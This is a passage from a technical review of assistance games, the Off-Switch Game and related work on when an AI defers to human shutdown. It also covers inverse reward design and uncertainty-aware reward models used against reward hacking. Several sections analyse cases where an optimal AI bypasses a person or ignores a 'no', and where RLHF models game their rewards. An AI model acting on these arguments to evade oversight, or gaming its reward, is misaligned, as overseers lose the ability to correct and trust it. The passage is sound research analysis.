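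$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t, a^H_t, a^R_t; \theta)\Big].$$

*Inverse reinforcement learning*, an earlier method, infers a person's reward function from their behaviour, but it has two drawbacks as a way to make machines helpful. A robot that adopted the reward function of someone who wants coffee would try to get coffee for itself, whereas a robot in an assistance game has the goal of getting coffee for the person. The method also assumes that the person does the task as efficiently as possible, which may be a poor way to teach it. Someone who makes a quick cup of coffee doesn't show the robot where the spare supplies are.

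Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give an example with paperclips and staples. The person makes two items, in any mix, and the robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ to the person and a staple $1-\theta$. Suppose $\theta$ is 0.52 and the robot starts out treating every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely.

A person who ignored the robot would make two paperclips, worth 1.04. The robot would conclude that $\theta$ was somewhere above 0.5 and make 90 paperclips, worth 46.8. If the person instead makes one item of each kind, the two items are worth 1. The robot then concludes that the person values both kinds about equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50. The person gives up 0.04 at first and gains 3.2 later. Both players benefit from teaching and learning, so the designers don't have to reward either.

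To play optimally, the machine needs to remember only the current state and its own probabilities over $\theta$. This makes assistance games much easier to solve than most games in which players have private information. Even so, *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) reports that planning over these probabilities takes too much computation for a robot to do while helping someone. Most early experiments therefore used about ten possible reward parameters or fewer, according to *AssistanceZero* (2025), which works with about $10^{400}$. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives efficient algorithms for a repeated version of the game. In the long run, these earn at least about 63% of what the best pair of policies would earn. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless a widely believed conjecture about computation is false.

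### The Off-Switch Game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, simplify the problem of shutdown to a single decision. A robot is considering an action that has utility $U$ for a person. The person knows $U$, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot can do three things:

- act at once, without letting the person intervene, which yields $U$;
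- switch itself off, which yields 0;
- propose the action and wait, after which the person either allows it, which yields $U$, or switches the robot off, which yields 0.

A rational person allows the action if $U$ is at least 0 and otherwise switches the robot off. Deferring therefore yields whichever is larger, $U$ or 0. The robot has to choose before it knows $U$, so it compares three expected utilities: $\mathbb{E}[U]$ for acting, 0 for switching off, and $\mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)]$ for deferring. Whatever $U$ turns out to be, $\max(U,0)$ is at least as large as $U$ and at least as large as 0. The same must then be true on average:

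$$\mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)] \;\ge\; \max(\mathbb{E}[U],\,0).$$

The difference between the two sides is the robot's incentive to defer,

$$\Delta = \min\big\{\mathbb{E}[\max(-U,0)],\ \mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)]\big\}.$$

If the robot would otherwise act, $\Delta$ is the expected harm that the person's veto prevents. If it would otherwise switch itself off, $\Delta$ is the expected benefit it would miss. The incentive is positive whenever the robot is unsure whether the action is good or bad.

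Suppose the robot believes that an action is worth +10 with probability 0.8 and −15 with probability 0.2. Acting has an expected utility of $0.8 \times 10 - 0.2 \times 15 = 5$, and switching off yields 0. If the robot defers, the person allows the action if it is good and blocks it if it is bad, so the expected utility is $0.8 \times 10 + 0.2 \times 0 = 8$. Deferring is better than acting by 3 because it avoids an expected harm of $0.2 \times 15 = 3$.

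A robot that is certain the action is worth +10 expects to get 10 whether it acts or asks, because it expects the person to agree. It therefore has no reason to defer, and it prefers to act if asking has any drawback or the person might make a mistake. If the robot is wrong and the action is really worth −15, a veto would save the person from harm, but a robot that is certain of +10 assigns the veto no value.

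The argument also assumes that what the person does is linked to what is good for them. Suppose lightning might strike the robot while it waits, and the robot survives to carry out its action with probability $p$, whatever the action's utility. Waiting then yields $p\,\mathbb{E}[U]$, which is never more than the better of acting immediately and switching off. The robot therefore has a reason to avoid lightning, even though it has no reason to avoid a sensible person's off switch.

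### When the person makes mistakes

Suppose the person makes the wrong choice with probability $e$, whether the action is good or bad. In the example, deferring now yields

$$0.8 \times 10 \times (1-e) - 0.2 \times 15 \times e = 8 - 11e.$$

Acting still yields 5, so the robot stops deferring once $e$ exceeds 3/11, or about 0.27. The limit falls quickly as the robot becomes more confident that the action is good:

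| Probability that the action is good | Expected utility of acting | Expected utility of deferring if the person never errs | Error rate above which the robot stops deferring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0 | 6 | 50% |
| 0.8 | 5 | 8 | 27% |
| 0.95 | 8.75 | 9.5 | 7.3% |
| 0.99 | 9.75 | 9.9 | 1.5% |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 0% |

A machine can be right not to defer to a person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe an autonomous car driving a toddler to preschool. The car has fairly good information about what it should do, and the toddler doesn't, so it would be irresponsible to show the toddler an off switch.

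People are also more likely to get a close decision wrong than an obvious one. To represent this, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues let the person allow an action with probability

$$\pi(U) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-U/\beta}},$$

where a larger $\beta$ means a less reliable person. With $\beta = 5$, the person in the example wrongly blocks the good action 12% of the time but wrongly allows the bad one only 5% of the time. Deferring is then worth about 6.9. It falls below 5 when $\beta$ is above about 11.5.

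If the robot's belief about $U$ is a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, its incentive to defer is

$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)] - |\mu|\Pr(C),$$

where $\pi'$ is the slope of $\pi$, and $C$ is the event that the person overrules what the robot would have done alone. The second term is what the robot would lose if the person overruled it at random, like the lightning. The first is larger when the person responds more strongly to $U$ and when the robot is less certain. Suppose that $\mu$ is 5 and the person never errs. With $\sigma = 10$ the incentive is about 2, but with $\sigma = 2$ it is only about 0.004, so a very small error rate would be enough to remove it.

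Designers could make the robot defer more readily by making it more uncertain than the evidence warrants, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that this can make it less useful. In their simulations, each customer gives the robot a noisy indication of what they want. The robot is most useful when its uncertainty matches the correct posterior. If it treats the indications as less reliable than they are, it becomes worse at choosing what to propose, and the loss is greater when it has more actions to choose from.

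Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, add the step in which the robot learns the person's preferences. The person first sends the robot a set of choices, such as which of two amounts of butter makes a better risotto. The robot uses them to work out a probability distribution over the person's possible utility functions, and then plays the Off-Switch Game with a new recipe as the proposed action. The robot's uncertainty now comes from having limited data, rather than from an assumption about what it believes. Their main result has four cases:

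| | Robot certain of the person's utility | Robot uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Person never errs | Deferring ties with the best alternative | Deferring is best |
| Person sometimes errs | Deferring is never best | Depends on how uncertain the robot is and how often the person errs |

When people are fallible, uncertainty is therefore necessary but not sufficient for deference. Benavoli and colleagues find much the same pattern when the person can say that two options are too close to call, and when they have several competing aims. But if communication reduces the payoff, a robot that is certain never defers, even to a perfect judge. An uncertain robot defers only if the expected gain exceeds that reduction. In the main example, it would stop asking if a question reduced the payoff by more than 3.

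### Would every machine want to learn?

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare deferring with gathering information, which a well-known theorem says can't make a decision-maker worse off on average. The statistician I. J. Good proved a version in 1967. Suppose someone can learn which of several pieces of evidence $E$ is true before choosing an action $a$. Then

$$\sum_E p(E)\,\max_a \mathbb{E}[u(a) \mid E] \;\ge\; \max_a \mathbb{E}[u(a)].$$

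The left-hand side is the expected utility of learning first, and the right-hand side is that of choosing now. Neth (2025) points out in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* that the theorem covers only agents who maximise expected utility, give up nothing to learn, and are certain that they will update correctly. Future machines might not meet these conditions.

Some decision rules give extra weight to bad outcomes, and designers may want a cautious machine to follow one. Neth notes that agents of this kind sometimes prefer not to learn, because they worry more about misleading evidence. One such rule takes the worst possible result and adds each improvement on it, multiplied by the *square* of the probability of doing at least that well. Suppose that an action is equally likely to be worth +10 or −15, and that the person errs 20% of the time. An expected-utility maximiser would ask, because asking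 is worth 2.5 and switching off is worth 0. The cautious machine values asking at

$$-15 + 15 \times 0.9^2 + 10 \times 0.4^2 = -1.25,$$

so it switches itself off without asking.

In this case the machine fails to defer but does no harm. With the original probability of 0.8, a machine using the same cautious rule keeps deferring until the person's error rate reaches about 33%, compared with 27% for an expected-utility maximiser. If the person never errs, deferring is at least as good as acting or switching off for every value of $U$, so almost any sensible decision rule would allow it. Neth's objection about decision rules therefore matters mainly when the person's answer might be misleading. It could matter more where doing nothing is also risky, because acting without asking might then be the safer choice under a cautious rule.

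Neth also argues that a machine has reason to doubt its own updating. Exact Bayesian updating is NP-hard, so no known method does it quickly for every large problem, and real machines will have to approximate. They are also physical systems, and their updating mechanisms can break. If a machine gives any probability to updating incorrectly, there is some decision for which it should turn down free information.

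This argument doesn't show how often such decisions arise. Benavoli and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations in which a robot received 30 noisy choices and then decided whether to defer. A robot that used a single best estimate of the person's utility, as an ordinary neural network would, never deferred. Three methods of representing the robot's uncertainty, two of them fairly crude, led to broadly similar decisions, and with each method the robot sometimes deferred. Approximate updating may therefore be good enough in many cases. But none of the simulated robots was uncertain about its own updating, so the simulations don't directly address Neth's argument.

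### Mistaking a yes for a no

Neth's other objection applies even if the machine satisfies every condition of Good's theorem. Neth uses Russell's example of Rob, an AI assistant deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Suppose Rob thinks the hotel's utility for Alice is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90. Booking at once has an expected utility of 40. If Rob asks first and Alice always answers correctly, she approves 90% of the time and the hotel's utility then averages 45, so asking has an expected utility of 40.5.

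Now suppose that Alice's answer fails to match her real preference with probability $\varepsilon$. Rob may mishear her, or she may be lying or deceiving herself. Asking is then worth

$$0.9 \times 45 \times (1-\varepsilon) - 0.1 \times 5 \times \varepsilon = 40.5 - 41\varepsilon,$$

and Rob does better to book without asking if $\varepsilon$ is above about 1.2%.

Rob still has no objection to learning, but Neth argues that deferring also takes away Rob's option to ignore the answer. Suppose $\varepsilon$ is 2% and Alice says no. Rob calculates that there is still a 16% chance that she would like the hotel. She would either like it a lot or dislike it only a little, so booking has an expected utility of about 2.8. Rob would be willing to hear Alice's answer, but would book the hotel whatever she said.

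That may be reasonable for a hotel, but it is alarming when nobody can reverse the decision. Neth uses another of Russell's examples, a plan to stop climate change that would turn the sky permanently orange. A robot that is confident in the plan and thinks people might misreport their preferences could carry it out without asking anyone.

People might also mislead a machine on purpose. In the model by Benavoli and colleagues, a person whose choices aren't random has no reason to lie, because the robot is trying to maximise that person's utility. But when a robot maximises the sum of many people's payoffs, as in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020), each person may gain by misrepresenting their preferences, as voters can in an election. In one version of the model, people show what they want by choosing options that affect their own payoffs before the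 robot acts. To exaggerate, they have to choose something worse for themselves, which reduces the temptation but may not remove it.

### When the machine knows things the person doesn't

The person in the Off-Switch Game knows everything relevant to the decision. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, including Russell, 2024) drops this assumption because an advanced AI system might have far more information than the people supervising it. In this version, the person still reasons perfectly and both players still want the same thing, but each sees only part of the situation.

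In one example, a person wants an AI assistant to delete some files. The person knows which operating system version the computer runs, and the assistant knows whether the deletion code is legacy or modern. The four combinations of version and code are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

| Operating system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

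Suppose the assistant always asks. A person with version 1.0 expects the code to be worth −1 on average, and refuses. A person with version 2.0 expects it to be worth 2, and approves. The expected payoff is 1. The assistant can do better by running legacy code at once and asking only about modern code, which the person approves on version 2.0. The expected payoff is then

$$\frac{3 - 1 + 0 + 5}{4} = \frac{7}{4}.$$

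The extra 3/4 comes from running legacy code on version 1.0, which a person who couldn't see the code would have refused. Garber and colleagues show that this is the only optimal way to play, so the assistant sometimes bypasses a perfectly rational person for that person's benefit.

They also prove that the assistant can always defer without loss if it knows nothing useful that the person doesn't, as in the original Off-Switch Game. If the person knows nothing useful that the assistant doesn't, they prove that the assistant never needs to defer.

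It would be natural to expect more deference as the person learns more, but this isn't always so. In a second example, there are three equally likely versions and two equally likely types of code:

| Operating system | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

Giving the person better information can lead the assistant to ask less. If the person can see only the first digit of the version number, the assistant does best by always asking, with an expected payoff of 1. If the person can see the whole number, always asking yields 7/6, but the assistant can get 4/3 by running code A without asking and asking only about code B, because the person can block B on version 1.0 and allow it on the other two.

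Communication can help or hurt in the same way. If the assistant in the first example could tell the person which type of code it had, it could always defer, and the expected payoff would rise to the maximum of 2. In general, an assistant that can report everything it sees can always defer without lowering the expected payoff. But Garber and colleagues also construct games in which the assistant can send only a few messages, and allowing one more message changes its best policy from always deferring to almost never deferring.

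These effects don't depend on clever coordination between the two players, since much the same happens if the person draws no conclusions from the assistant's decision to ask. For a person like this, better information can even lower the payoff, so the assistant could have a reason to keep them less informed.

Garber and colleagues don't know how often real situations resemble their examples. Their model has only one round, and asking the person doesn't reduce the payoff. By definition, the assistant raises the shared payoff when it fails to defer, so it isn't obvious why anyone should object. Garber and colleagues reply that the payoff function may leave out some of what people care about. If it does, an assistant that bypasses the person to raise the payoff is optimising a proxy.

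### The case for uncertain machines

Defenders of Russell's proposal can accept most of these results. The car that ignores a toddler and the assistant that runs legacy code both serve people better by not asking. A machine that obeyed every instruction, even those very likely to be mistakes, would often be less helpful and sometimes dangerous.

Neth replies that failing to defer is only as sensible as the machine's prior. Russell's proposal was attractive because designers don't know how to write a correct reward function. But if deference depends on the prior, they need a correct prior over people's preferences, which may be just as hard to write.

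This is a serious problem, but a prior can be quite inaccurate and still lead to deference. Suppose the action is worth +10 or −15, as before, and the person errs 5% of the time. The robot defers if it puts the probability that the action is good between about 7% and 97%. It is easier for designers to keep the machine's estimate within this wide range than to get it exactly right. The danger is a machine that is very confident and wrong, because of either a bad prior or what it has learned. A later section covers both.

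The defenders can also say that the model leaves out a reason to defer. The person in the Off-Switch Game cares only about what the action does, not about whether the robot asked. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) argues that an agent that cares about respecting human preferences would not be indifferent between following an order and evading it, even if the results were otherwise the same. Suppose that bypassing the person in the main example makes that person worse off by 2, because people dislike having a machine overrule them. Acting is then worth 3 instead of 5, and the robot keeps deferring until the error rate reaches 5/11, or about 45%. This helps only if the machine has learned that people feel this way.

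The proposal is harder to defend as a guarantee. Russell describes the goal as machines that are "provably beneficial", and summarises the Off-Switch Game by saying that an uncertain robot has a non-negative incentive to let people switch it off. The summary leaves out the condition that the person chooses well. Neth argues that strong assumptions about the machine and the person make such a proof possible but may not hold in practice, and that weaker ones would cover more machines but prove very little. A machine that defers in nearly every case could still do something irreversible in the one case where it does not defer.

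Some researchers have looked for ways to make a machine defer that don't depend on its uncertainty about preferences. *The Oversight Game* (2025) describes a framework by Nayebi (2025) that uses a *lexicographic* utility, in which one aim takes absolute priority over another. If deferring ranks above the task, the machine has no reason to bypass the person, however confident it is in its plan. But it would also defer however often the person is wrong, so a car built this way would stop whenever the toddler pressed the button.

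## How can a machine treat a written objective as evidence?

A designer who writes a reward function gives the machine a lot of information about what they want, even if parts of the function are wrong. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) propose that the machine treat the function as evidence about the true objective, rather than as a definition of it. The machine infers which objectives would have made this function a sensible one to write, then acts cautiously where those objectives differ.

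"Inverse Reward Design" gives the example of an engineer who wants a robot to drive to a target. She expects it to encounter dirt paths and grass, so she writes a reward for getting there quickly and staying off the grass. The reward works on the terrain she expected. But when the robot reaches lava, which she never considered, it drives straight through because that is the shortest route.

The designer's tests contained no lava, so a reward with a heavy penalty for lava would have produced the same behaviour in them. Her choice of reward is therefore good evidence about grass but no evidence about lava. A robot can work this out if it knows where she tested the reward.

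### From the written reward to the intended one

A route $\xi$ has a list of features $\phi(\xi)$, such as its length and the number of grass cells it crosses. Its reward is a weighted sum of them, $w^\top\phi(\xi)$. The engineer has true weights $w^*$ in mind but writes proxy weights $\tilde w$. Let $\tilde\phi(\tilde w)$ be the average features of the routes that a robot following $\tilde w$ would take in the training environment. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that she writes $\tilde w$ with probability

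$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta\, w^{*\top}\tilde\phi(\tilde w)\big)}{Z(w^*)}, \qquad Z(w^*) = \int \exp\big(\beta\, w^{*\top}\tilde\phi(v)\big)\,dv,$$

where $v$ runs over all the proxies she could have written. A proxy is likely if it leads to behaviour in training that is good by her true reward. The number $\beta$ represents her skill. At zero she writes a reward at random, and at high values she almost always writes one of the best. Bayesian updating then gives a posterior over $w^*$.

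An invented example has three candidates for the true reward, all equally likely at first. Each subtracts 1 per step.

- Under candidate A, a grass cell costs 2 and a lava cell costs 20.
- Under candidate B, a grass cell costs 2 and a lava cell is *worth* 20, since unfamiliar terrain could be valuable.
- Under candidate C, neither grass nor lava matters.

In training, the robot can take a dirt route of six steps or a shortcut of four steps, two of them on grass. The engineer can write a proxy that penalises grass, which leads the robot to take the dirt route, or one that ignores grass, which leads it to take the shortcut. She penalises grass. Under A and B, the dirt route is worth −6 and the shortcut −8, so with $\beta = 1$ she would make this choice with probability

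$$\frac{e^{-6}}{e^{-6}+e^{-8}} \approx 0.88.$$

Under C the shortcut is worth −4 and the probability is only 0.12, so the posterior is about 47% for A, 47% for B and 6% for C. The robot has learned that grass probably matters but can't tell A from B.

Without the denominator $Z$, the three candidates would still be equally likely, because the dirt route is worth −6 under all of them. But $Z$ is very hard to compute in a realistic problem. It is a sum over the infinitely many proxies the engineer could have written, and for each one the robot has to solve a planning problem to find out how it would have behaved. The sum is also different for every candidate.

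Hadfield-Menell and colleagues try two approximations. One uses a random sample of proxies in place of the full set, and adds the candidate itself to the sample because this helped in practice. The other replaces the sum over proxies with a sum over routes:

$$Z(w) \approx \Big(\int \exp\big(w^\top\phi(\xi)\big)\,d\xi\Big)^{\beta}.$$

This turns the problem into ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. The robot computes how the written reward would make it behave in training, treats that behaviour as if the engineer had demonstrated it $\beta$ times, and infers which rewards would explain the demonstrations.

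### Averaging, caution and asking

Having a posterior doesn't make the robot careful. Suppose it now has to choose between a four-step route that crosses one lava cell and an eight-step route on dirt. The table gives the true reward for each route under each candidate.

| What the robot does | A: lava costs 20 | B: lava is worth 20 | C: lava doesn't matter | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximises the written reward | −24 | 16 | −4 | −4 |
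| Maximises the average over candidates | −24 | 16 | −4 | −4 |
| Maximises the worst case | −8 | −8 | −8 | −8 |
| Asks what lava is worth, then chooses | −8 | 16 | −4 | 3.5 |

A robot that maximises the average drives through the lava, just like one that follows the written reward. Because the reward is a weighted sum,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[w^\top\phi(\xi)\big] = \mathbb{E}[w]^\top\phi(\xi),$$

so only the average weights matter. The average weight on lava is zero, the value it would have had if the engineer had simply left it out. As with the publication program, an expected-utility maximiser that can't learn any more simply maximises the average. It might still avoid lava, but only if the average happens to be bad. If lava were merely neutral under B, the short route would average −13.4 and the robot would take the long way.

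Hadfield-Menell and colleagues make their robot cautious by using a different decision rule. The robot samples candidate reward functions from the posterior and picks the route whose lowest reward across the sample is highest. In the example, this avoids a loss of 16 if A is true but gives up a gain of 24 if B is true. They acknowledge the drawback that such a robot would also avoid an unexpected pot of gold.

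If the robot can ask, it doesn't need a cautious rule. Asking raises the average utility from −4 to 3.5, so even an ordinary expected-utility maximiser would ask unless asking reduced utility by more than about 7.5. This is the same incentive as in the Off-Switch Game. A cautious rule is more useful when nobody can answer in time.

The worst-case rule also depends on the zero point of each candidate reward. Adding 30 to every route's reward under A doesn't change the routes' ranking under A. But the lava route then scores 6 under A, 16 under B and −4 under C, so its worst case is −4. The long route's worst case is still −8, so the robot now drives through the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore measured each reward relative to a reference point. Of those they tried, the average behaviour in training worked best, probably because the new maps usually still allowed similar routes.

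They also found it safer to take the worst case separately at each step than over a whole route. A sample of candidates then protects the robot if each dangerous terrain is penalised by at least one candidate, whereas over a whole route a single candidate has to penalise all of them.

### Tests in Lavaland

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method in a simulated grid called Lavaland. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, while lava covered 5% of the test maps. They compared a robot that took the proxy literally with robots that used each of the two approximations, and counted the runs in which the robot entered lava. There were four versions of the task:

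- *Side effects.* The robot can recognise lava, but nothing in training shows what weight lava should have.
- *Reward hacking.* Two sensors agree in training. In the test, lava looks like grass to one sensor and like the target to the other.
- *Raw observations.* The robot sees only 50 numbers for each cell. The designer fits a linear reward to 1,000 examples of the familiar terrains.
- *Classifier features.* The designer trains a classifier to label each cell as dirt, grass or target, and attaches the reward to the labels.

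The paper gives the rates of entering lava only in a chart. The robots that inferred the true reward did substantially better than the robot that took the written reward literally, and they avoided lava reliably in the first two versions. With raw observations, they avoided it even though the designer had forgotten that lava might exist. Many sets of weights on the 50 numbers fit the familiar terrains equally well but give lava different rewards, and the worst-case rule makes the robot avoid terrain where the rewards differ in this way.

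All the robots did much worse with classifier features. The classifier was fairly likely to label at least one lava cell as a target. A robot that plans with these labels can't be cautious about a new kind of cell when the classifier has already labelled it as a familiar one.

No human designers took part in these tests. The method assumes that designers make independent random errors, but real designers may make the same mistake systematically. It is also hard to scale because the inference requires solving many planning problems.

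### Asking the questions that matter

The engineer's final reward shows only which behaviour she thinks is best in training. It contains little information about how she would rank the other behaviours, and that ranking may matter outside training. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) introduces a method that gets this information by asking her questions.

One example is a program that books flights. The user would pay \$5 to avoid a stop and \$3 to avoid flying overnight. At first she rewards the program only for a low price, and it picks a \$6 flight with a stop. She adds a penalty for stops, the program switches to the \$7 non-stop flight she wanted, and she considers the objective finished. But she has forgotten to penalise overnight flights, so the program later books a cheap overnight flight that she dislikes.

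Inverse reward design alone can't prevent this mistake, because her final reward shows only that the \$7 flight is the best of those in training. The active version asks her to choose between two reward functions. Both ignore stops, but one would pick the \$6 overnight flight and the other an \$8 daytime flight. She wants neither flight but prefers the \$8 one. The program infers that avoiding a night flight matters more to her than saving \$2, and buys the right ticket next time.

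To choose a question $q$, the program calculates how much the answer $a$ should reveal about the true reward $r^*$:

$$H(a \mid q) - \mathbb{E}_{r^*}\big[H(a \mid q, r^*)\big].$$

Here $H$ is *entropy*, a measure of uncertainty in bits. The first term is the program's uncertainty about the user's answer, and the second is the uncertainty that would remain if it were told what she wanted. Suppose two candidates are equally likely. If each would lead her to give a different, definite answer, the question gives one bit of information. If she would choose her answer by tossing a coin under either candidate, both terms are one bit, so the question gives no information.

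Several small questions can also reveal more than one large one. A perfectly rational user who picks the best of 10 reward functions can give only 10 different answers. If she compares them in pairs instead, her answers can reveal her full ranking, which is one of about 3.6 million possible orders.

Mindermann and colleagues tested the method on choosing among 100 flights with 20 features each, and on a navigation task. After as few as five questions about small sets of rewards, the program did better in new environments than ordinary inverse reward design, even when the questions were chosen at random. Actively chosen questions improved the results further. But the users were simulated, and the program had an exactly correct model of how they made mistakes, which it might not have with real users.

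In these tests the program planned with the average of its posterior, so it had no built-in caution and all the improvement came from asking the user questions. In each question the user only compares behaviour in the training environment, so the answers can't reveal how the user values anything missing from it, such as lava. Mindermann and colleagues suggest designing new training environments to fill such gaps.

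### Ensembles of reward models

Calculating a posterior over everything a user might want from a language model takes far too much computing power. Developers can instead train an *ensemble*, a group of reward models trained on the same comparisons but started from different random settings. The reward is uncertain where the models' scores differ.

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) compared three ways to combine the scores: take their mean, take the lowest, or subtract a multiple of their variance from the mean. Suppose five models give one answer the scores 6, 6, 6, 6 and 1, and all give another answer a 4. The first answer has the higher mean, 5 against 4. But its lowest score is 1, and subtracting half its variance of 4 from the mean leaves 3, so the second answer ranks higher under both cautious rules.

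Coste and colleagues used much the same set-up as Gao and colleagues, with a large gold model in place of people. They also trained some reward models on data with 25% of the labels flipped, to imitate disagreement between human raters. In best-of-$n$ sampling with up to 12,500 answers, neither cautious rule led to overoptimisation, while the mean did when the labels were noisy. With reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced overoptimisation but prevented it only when combined with a small KL penalty. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large to prevent it, which noticeably reduced the model's performance.

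Even the mean did better than a single model. Averaging partly cancels errors that differ between models, which leaves less error for optimisation to select. But averaging doesn't penalise answers on which the models disagree.

In *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) show that all three rules are versions of one formula. They imagine an adversary who can shift probability towards low rewards but pays a price $c$ for each unit of KL divergence. The resulting reward is

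$$\tilde r = -c\,\ln \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-r/c}\big].$$

This value approaches the mean when the penalty $c$ for shifting is very large, and the lowest score as $c$ falls to zero. If the rewards follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, it equals $\mu - \sigma^2/2c$, which is the variance rule. In the example, the disputed answer is worth 4.8 at $c = 10$, which is still more than the other answer's 4, but only 2.6 at $c = 1$.

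The variance rule can be badly wrong when the scores aren't normally distributed. At $c = 0.25$, it gives the disputed answer a reward of −3, lower than any model's score, whereas the full formula gives 1.4. Small ensembles add further error. With five models, the estimated variance is typically off by about 71%, according to Hahami and colleagues. They also derive an *optimistic* formula from a standard Bayesian treatment of reinforcement learning, in which uncertainty raises the reward. At $c = 1$, this formula gives the disputed answer a reward of 5.8, which is above its mean score. So being Bayesian about the reward doesn't guarantee caution. Their paper is theoretical and doesn't test which rule works best.

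### When all the models make the same mistake

Cautious rules help only if the reward models disagree about bad answers. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that reward models often don't. For each task and model size, the researchers trained 25 reward models by pretraining five language models from scratch and fine-tuning each one five times. The 25 were nearly equally accurate on ordinary test data but scored answers produced by optimisation quite differently. Models from different pretraining runs disagreed most.

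Ensembles of separately pretrained reward models therefore worked best. When an ensemble of the largest such models picked the best of many summaries, an evaluator preferred its choice to an unoptimised summary 90% of the time. The figure was 87.3% for ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning and 85.3% for single models. The rule for combining scores made little difference, though the mean was usually at or near the top and taking the lowest score generally did worse.

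But even the best ensembles allowed reward hacking. A chatbot trained with one wrote about half its answers as lists, although only about 8% of the answers in the human comparisons were lists. Summaries doubled in length when the reward was for quality, and became short and left out numbers when it was for factual accuracy, which left less room for error. Every model in the ensemble rewarded these changes, so there was little or no disagreement to penalise, and no rule based on disagreement could have stopped them.

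These results are less encouraging than those of Coste and colleagues, and probably a better guide to practice, because people made the comparisons in two of the three tasks, although larger models still did the final scoring. They also point to an important limit of ensembles. Inverse reward design is meant to account for every reward that fits the training evidence, whereas an ensemble contains only the few that training happened to produce. In Lavaland, five reward models might all have treated lava as a kind of dirt.

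### Recent reward models that estimate their uncertainty

One alternative estimates uncertainty from how different an answer is from the training data. *RewardUQ* (2026) includes a method of this kind, a Bayesian version of a reward model's final layer. If $z$ is the language model's numerical representation of an answer, the uncertainty is

$$\sqrt{z^\top H^{-1} z},$$

where $H$ adds up how the answers in each training comparison differed. Suppose there are two features. In 99 comparisons the answers differed by one unit in the first feature and not at all in the second, and the prior adds 1 to each total. An answer with one unit of the first feature then has an uncertainty of 0.1. One with a unit of the second has an uncertainty of 1, which is what a cautious system needs to know about lava. The method works only if the representation shows that an unfamiliar answer is unfamiliar, so it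 could fail in the same way as the terrain classifier.

*RewardUQ* compared this method with two kinds of ensemble and a method that randomly switches off parts of a network. None was consistently best. The starting model mattered more than the method, and methods that kept the language model fixed did much better if that model had already been trained to judge answers. The comparison measured the accuracy of the rewards and uncertainty estimates but didn't use them to train a policy, so it can't show which method best prevents reward hacking.

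Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, take uncertainty about rewards into account during training. GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method, compares several answers to the same prompt by subtracting the group's mean reward from each answer's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. In one of their examples, a padded answer wrongly gets 20 points and a good, short one gets 8. The group's mean is 9, so the good answer gets an adjusted score of −0.15 and the padded one gets +1.66, which pushes the model towards padding. Their reward model predicts a range for each reward, and answers with wide ranges have less influence on training.

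Pan and colleagues prove that the ranges contain the true reward at a chosen rate, such as 90% of the time, if new answers come from the same distribution as the calibration data. Reinforcement learning moves the answers away from that distribution, so the guarantee is weakest where reward hacking is most likely. They still report less reward hacking in experiments on three preference datasets.

Other developers report similar gains. Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026) say in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* that their model substantially reduces overoptimisation by suppressing misleading features such as length and style. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) reports 93.6% fewer incidents of reward hacking, but in small grid worlds. All these results come from the methods' own developers.

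### An assistant that learns the goal by watching

Penalising uncertainty makes a system avoid doubtful answers but doesn't help it find out what people want. *AssistanceZero* describes an assistant that learns this. It was trained by solving an assistance game in Minecraft, a block-building video game. A person has a plan of a house, which the assistant can't see. Both earn a point for each action that brings the building closer to the plan and lose one for each that takes it further away.

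The assistant maximises its expected reward and is no more cautious than that requires. If it is 80% sure that a block belongs somewhere, it expects to gain 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 by placing it there. Taking that risk is reasonable here because a mistake loses only one point and either player can remove the block. The assistant can also wait for more evidence, or start with work that requires little knowledge of the plan, such as digging out the foundations once the person has marked their outline.

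A standard reinforcement learning algorithm failed at this task. Early in training, most of the blocks it placed were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. AssistanceZero separates predicting the goal from choosing actions. A neural network predicts which block belongs in each position and what the person will do next. A search procedure adapted from AlphaZero, a system that plays chess and Go, then uses these predictions to compare possible sequences of actions.

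Training also needs a simulated person. Simulated players that simply maximised the reward built much faster than real people, while those that only imitated people built too slowly. The researchers combined imitation with planning, using 18 recorded sessions with five people. They then tested the assistant with this simulated player on houses it had not seen:

| Assistant | House completed | Actions by the simulated player | Share built by the assistant |
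|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Trained to imitate an expert helper | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

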